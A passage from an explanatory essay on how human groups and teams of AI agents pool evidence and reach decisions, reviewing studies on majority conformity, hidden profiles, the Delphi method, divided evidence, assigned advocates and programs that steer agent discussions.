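where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose that 60% of a group favours the first option, so *m* is 0.2. With β at 2, an agent chooses that option 69% of the time, so its lead tends to grow. With β at 0.5, the agent chooses it only 55% of the time, so the lead tends to shrink. The dividing line is at β = 1.

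A larger group needs a stronger majority force, β, to reach full agreement. An agent that sees everyone else agree still chooses the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), and a larger group has more agents who might do so. The required β is roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

The majority force also tends to weaken as groups grow, so each model has a largest group that can reliably agree. An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, puts this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit in groups of up to 1,000 agents. All of these models are at least two years old. The "human scale" in the title is Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships a person can maintain, so the comparison does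 not show how large a group of people could agree on the same task.

In these experiments, an option becomes the right one once everybody has chosen it. Conventions work the same way, as with the stretcher-bearers who both expected to turn left, so an agent loses nothing by joining the majority on whether to write the day or the month first. But agreement doesn't change the date a contract expired, so an agent that joins a wrong majority on that question only removes a useful objection.

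De Marzo and colleagues gave their agents no evidence for either option, so agents may follow the majority less when they have evidence. If they followed it just as strongly, an agent with a β of 2 would keep the right answer only about 2% of the time when all its peers gave the same wrong one. The University of Konstanz reports in *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* that a follow-up study by the team found that agents that behaved well individually made wrong decisions together while in complete agreement.

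## What makes a group bring out and use what its members know?

A group can fail to use what its members know because nobody mentions the important facts, or because members hear them but keep their first choice. In human groups, real disagreement before the discussion seems to help with both problems, while procedures that only bring out more facts have often left decisions unchanged. AI teams respond strongly to simple instructions to share evidence, so it is hard to tell how much the more elaborate methods add.

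### Amount and bias

Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, name two things a group has to get right, which they call intensity and bias. Intensity is how much information members exchange and how thoroughly they think about it, and bias is how one-sidedly they do so. Both apply to discussing information and to processing it, so a group can go wrong in four ways. In a hiring panel, they might look like this:

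| | Too little | Biased |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing facts | The panel agrees after five minutes | Members mostly mention what everyone has read in the CV |
| Processing facts | Members hear a new fact but don't think about it | Members doubt any fact that counts against their favourite |

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. A longer meeting gives members time to mention more facts, but it doesn't stop them from explaining those facts away.

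Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, suggest that groups fail to solve hidden profiles because they pool too little information, and that favouring shared facts is not the real obstacle. This makes sense because members learn nothing from facts they already know and can change their minds only if they hear enough unshared ones, however long the group spends on the rest. The paper also reports that groups sometimes failed even when nothing had gone wrong in the discussion, so part of the problem must lie in how individual members process what they hear.

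### Private answers and known experts

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for questions that nobody could settle by measurement, such as how military technology would change. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. The facilitator therefore gets independent first answers, and nobody has to contradict a superior in public.

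Private answers don't solve a hidden profile by themselves. The three judges described earlier would all write "B", and the summary would show unanimous support for B. The method can reveal that A is better only if the experts also share the facts they have.

Asking members for an answer first can lead them to stick to a wrong choice, as many of Faulmüller's participants did. When members hold different facts, a facilitator could reduce this risk by collecting facts in the first round and asking for judgments in the second. But every round takes time, and Nello, writing about clinical panels, describes the method as slow and resource intensive.

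An easier step is to tell everyone who is expert in what. In 1995, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum gave members of three-person groups extra clues about different suspects in a murder case. Groups discussed more of the unshared clues when all the members knew who had the extra information about each suspect. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) reported in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* that merely warning members that their information differed did not reduce the bias towards shared facts. Members who have only been warned know that somebody may have extra information, but not whom to ask about what.

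Greitemeyer and colleagues object that hardly anyone in practice knows beforehand which facts are shared. That is true of individual facts, but members often know enough to assign roles. For example, a hiring panel can easily establish that only one member has spoken to the candidate's former employer.

### Giving agents different evidence

Dividing evidence among members can create a hidden profile, but it can also keep them from all making the same mistake. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in InfoDelphi, a system in which three AI agents forecast whether an event will happen.

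The system starts with up to 20 documents about the event. All three agents receive the half that seem most relevant, and the system divides the rest among them, so each agent also has a few that the others don't. Each agent then estimates a probability and writes an argument that cites its documents. The others see the argument and the cited documents, but not the probability. After a second round, the system averages the three probabilities and moves the result towards "no", because the model tends to be overconfident.

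The researchers tested InfoDelphi with GPT-5.4-mini on 250 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and 231 from FutureX, a forecasting test. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). Lower scores are better.

| Arrangement | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, agents exchange arguments and probabilities | 0.182 | 0.243 |
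| Same evidence, agents exchange only arguments | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| Divided evidence, agents exchange only arguments | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| The same, with the correction towards "no" | 0.158 | 0.201 |
| The same probability for every question | 0.178 | 0.229 |

Ordinary debate (first row) was the best of the nine rival methods. It still did worse than giving every question the same probability, equal to the true share of "yes" outcomes (last row), which a real forecaster would not know in advance. InfoDelphi did better than both, and it beat debate by 13% on Polymarket and 18% on FutureX, or by about 9% on each without the final correction.

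Li, Tao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from deliberation disappears when all agents get the same evidence. But the debating agents also saw one another's probabilities. On the Polymarket questions, hiding those probabilities alone helped as much as also dividing the evidence among the agents. On FutureX, hiding them made almost no difference, and dividing the evidence produced nearly all of the gain. Each change can therefore help, but two sets of questions aren't enough to establish when.

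The paper's mathematical argument for dividing evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agents would do even better if each read all of it. Suppose each of 20 documents has an independent error with variance 1, and an agent's error is the average of the errors in the documents it reads. If three agents share ten documents and divide the other ten, each reads about 13, and their average forecast has an error variance of 0.0625. That is 17% less than the 0.075 they would have if they all read the same 13, but more than the 0.05 they would have if they all read all 20. The debating agents did read all the documents, so this argument can't explain why they lost.

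The agents in ordinary debate probably lost because they copied one another. After one round, the spread of their forecasts fell by about three quarters and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. Forecasts stayed further apart when the evidence was divided among the agents.

Dividing the evidence is safer when documents overlap, as news reports about one event usually do. When the system assigned documents at random instead of by relevance, the score hardly changed, which suggests that few of the documents were essential. In HiddenBench, the set of hidden profiles for AI teams described earlier, every private fact matters, and dividing the facts made teams much less accurate.

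### Delaying preferences and organising the facts

Members often begin a discussion by saying which option they prefer. In experiments that Mojzisch reports in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, people were more likely to solve a hidden profile if they did not learn the other members' preferences at the start.

A similar remedy, telling a group to collect all its information before anyone states a preference, has worked less well. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite three studies in which this instruction failed to reduce the bias towards shared facts or even increased it. Members who don't state their preferences may still mention mostly the facts that support them. These studies also measured bias in what groups discussed, whereas Mojzisch's measured the quality of their decisions. A group can talk mainly about shared facts and still hear enough to choose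 correctly.

Talking by computer instead of face to face mostly failed to reduce the bias, as did holding members accountable for the decision. Giving members less information to remember did reduce it, and so did presenting the task as a problem with a correct answer instead of a matter of judgment. But real groups can rarely choose how much there is to know or what kind of question they face.

Longer discussions should help, because if members avoid repeating themselves, they run out of shared facts and turn to unshared ones. But many groups stop looking for new facts as soon as they agree on an option. Ranking every option might delay agreement, because members also have to discuss the options they like least. Andrea Hollingshead reported in 1996 that ranking could help groups decide, but the next experiment shows that it is not enough on its own.

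Organising the facts changes how people process them. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people working on hidden profiles were more likely to identify the best and worst options if they listed and structured all the information about each one. They worked alone, so the study does not show whether groups would do the same. Still, making a list takes little effort, and members then don't have to remember everything.

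### Advocates who argue on instruction

If disagreement makes people look for more facts, a group might create it by assigning each member a side to argue. Greitemeyer and colleagues tested this with 28 groups of three students. Each group made four decisions, such as which flat to rent, by ranking three options. In half of the groups, each member argued for one option, whatever they preferred. They switched options every three minutes, so after nine minutes every member had argued for all three. They then had four minutes to talk freely and decide. The other groups talked freely for up to 13 minutes.

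The groups with advocates mentioned 76% of the shared facts and 44% of the unshared ones, compared with 69% and 38% in the other groups. They also improved with practice, mentioning 37% of the unshared facts in their first discussion and 49% in their fourth.

Yet their decisions were not significantly better. The first three decisions were hidden profiles. The two kinds of group together solved only 7% of them, whereas guessing would have solved a third. When a majority favoured one option beforehand, the group chose it in 74 of 81 cases. Groups found the right option only when at least one member had preferred it from the start.

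Greitemeyer and colleagues think that members undervalued facts that contradicted their first choice. The way the researchers divided the facts suggests another reason. Each member had read three good and three bad facts about the right option, and the other two members held six more good ones. About the most tempting option, each member had read six good facts and two bad ones, and the others held four more bad ones. Suppose that members remember everything, count all facts equally and hear a fraction *u* of the others' unshared facts. Subtracting bad facts from good ones gives

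right option: 3 + 6*u* − 3 = 6*u*

tempting option: 6 − (2 + 4*u*) = 4 − 4*u*

The right option comes out ahead only if *u* is greater than 0.4. In free discussion, *u* was 0.38, slightly too low. With advocates, it was 0.44, which put the right option ahead by only 2.6 to 2.2, and a little forgetting or loyalty to a first choice would reverse that. The experiment therefore shows only that this procedure did not bring out many more facts, not that bringing out facts is useless. With 14 groups of each kind, it could also have missed a moderate improvement.

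Many earlier studies found that devil's advocates and similar techniques improve group decisions, but Greitemeyer and colleagues point out that the members of those groups all had the same information. An appointed critic may help people think harder about facts they already have, and even someone working alone can benefit from a written critique, but this is different from getting members to share information that only one of them has.

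### Members who really disagree

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, used existing disagreement. Students read about four candidates for a job as an airline pilot and privately chose one. The experimenters then formed groups of three based on those choices. The best candidate had seven good and three bad points, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But the information on each member's sheet made the best candidate look worse than the rest.

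| Members before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% of 28 |
| Disagreed, and nobody was right | 26% of 46 |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 62% of 42 |
| Had read all the facts | 100% of 19 |

Every member of the groups in the second row started out wrong, so neither a vote nor following the best member could have produced the right answer. About a quarter of these groups found it by talking. Groups in which one member disagreed with the other two were right as often as groups in which all three disagreed with one another, about 43% of the time, counting groups with and without a correct member.

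Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%. The groups that disagreed were also less inclined to keep repeating shared facts and facts that suited their own preferences. In groups with no correct member, the amount of discussion mattered more than its bias. A correct member helped more directly, by arguing for the best candidate. Groups with such a member mentioned 77% of the facts about that candidate, compared with 58% in the other groups that disagreed.

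The experimenters could not randomly assign people's preferences. Students who chose correctly despite the misleading sheet may have been better judges or more persuasive, which could explain part of the rise from 26% to 62%. This objection applies less to the rise from 7% to 26%, because nobody in those groups was right beforehand.

The pilot task was also easier, so the difference in results may not come from whether the disagreement was real or assigned. By the same calculation as before, members needed to hear only a quarter of one another's unshared facts for the best candidate to come out ahead. The groups with divided facts mentioned 55% of these facts on average, over twice as many as they needed, and 35% of the groups chose correctly. Many of the groups that chose wrongly had probably heard enough facts but either forgot them or gave them too little weight. Real disagreement may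 help with this too, since members who have met sensible people with other opinions have a reason to doubt their own. An experiment would have to use both kinds of disagreement on the same task to show which works better.

### Managing what AI agents say next

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) describe a program that manages a discussion among AI agents one message at a time. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The program uses these reports and the discussion text to measure how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added new evidence, and whether the group is becoming confident without evidence.

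It then makes one of four requests. It can ask the agent that disagrees most with the group to challenge the leading answer or explain a disagreement, or it can ask the agent that has spoken least to give a new fact or contribute to the discussion. Some versions can also end the discussion and call a vote.

In tests of 12 models on HiddenBench, teams whose agents took turns were right 26% of the time on average. When the program chose moves by fixed rules, teams were right 83% of the time, 13 percentage points more often than agents that had every fact but did not discuss them. A version that learned from only five of the tasks reached 73% on the other 60.

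The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from choosing the right move at the right time. Under the program, every speaker also received an instruction to share relevant evidence and to say clearly if that evidence ruled out an option. As described earlier, an instruction to share everything was enough to double the score of GPT-4.1's teams. Babu and colleagues also found that letting agents speak in turn worked nearly as well as having the program choose speakers. The agents that had all the facts answered without discussion, so they did far less computation than the teams that beat them.

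When a group stops discussing can also matter. In one test with a small Qwen model, the program picked at random among the moves it considered acceptable. When a language model that could not end the discussion proposed the moves, discussions lasted 9.5 rounds and 83% succeeded. When voting was also possible, they lasted 5.4 rounds and 63% succeeded. In the main comparison, however, both versions averaged 80%, so a well-timed vote need not reduce accuracy.

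The method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the program's proposed move will be close to the best available one, as measured by the program's own score for how well the discussion is going. It does not guarantee that the team's answer is right.

### Asking agents what the others may know

A much simpler method is to add a paragraph to each agent's instructions. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) told agents to consider what evidence the others might have or lack, and why they might be recommending an option, before each message and before the final decision. The agents kept these thoughts private and used them to choose what to ask or share.

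On HiddenBench, this raised accuracy from 67.4% to 75.3% for a Qwen model and from 71.5% to 79.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Scores also rose by four or five points on a test in which agents gather answers from different websites. The paragraph told agents to share evidence that others might lack, so the gain may come from that instruction rather than from thinking about other minds.

The starting scores differ widely between papers. Ruan and colleagues' DeepSeek agents scored 71.5% in ordinary discussion, while the same model scored 38% in Babu and colleagues' comparison. Its successor scored 24.6% in Imel and colleagues' study, which allowed only two rounds of very short messages. These differences are several times larger than the gain from the extra paragraph. A remedy that helps a lot with one form of ordinary discussion might therefore add little to another, and we can't rank the remedies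 by comparing scores from different papers.

### What carries over to AI teams, and what it costs

| Remedy | Cost for people | Cost for AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers first | Several rounds of questionnaires, if they use the Delphi method | None in a debate, which collects them anyway |
| Divided evidence | Someone has to sort and distribute it | About 20% less text to read than in a debate |
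| Real disagreement | About ten more minutes per decision | Finding models or evidence that lead to different answers |
| Assigned advocates | Nine minutes of structured argument | A longer instruction |
| A program that chooses each move | | At least 20 model calls per message |
| Considering what others know | A reminder | A longer instruction |

In a team of four, Consilience makes 20 calls because it tries out all four before it accepts a move. Each trial takes five calls, one for a message and one for each agent's new report.

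Expert roles should be easier to use with AI agents than with people, because a developer who hands out the documents knows which agent has which. The practical objection that Greitemeyer and colleagues raise therefore does not apply. A general warning that others may have different facts seems a weak remedy for both people and agents, since it helped GPT-4.1's teams less than an instruction to share everything did.

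Real disagreement is harder to get among copies of one model, since copies given similar facts usually reach the same first answer. Appointing a dissenter may work better for agents than for people. It clearly helped teams of GPT-4.1 agents, perhaps because agents give up a first choice more easily once they see new evidence. Longer discussion transfers less well from people to agents, as it eventually made the GPT-4.1 teams less accurate.

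Agents also make it easy to separate collecting facts from deciding. Greitemeyer and colleagues raise the possibility that one person should make such decisions, using the others only as sources of information. That person must not already favour an option, and someone like that may be hard to find in a small organisation. With one more call, a developer can give the team's collected facts to a fresh copy of a model. The copy should probably get a plain list of facts without the discussion, since reading the discussion lowered accuracy in Imel and colleagues' experiment.
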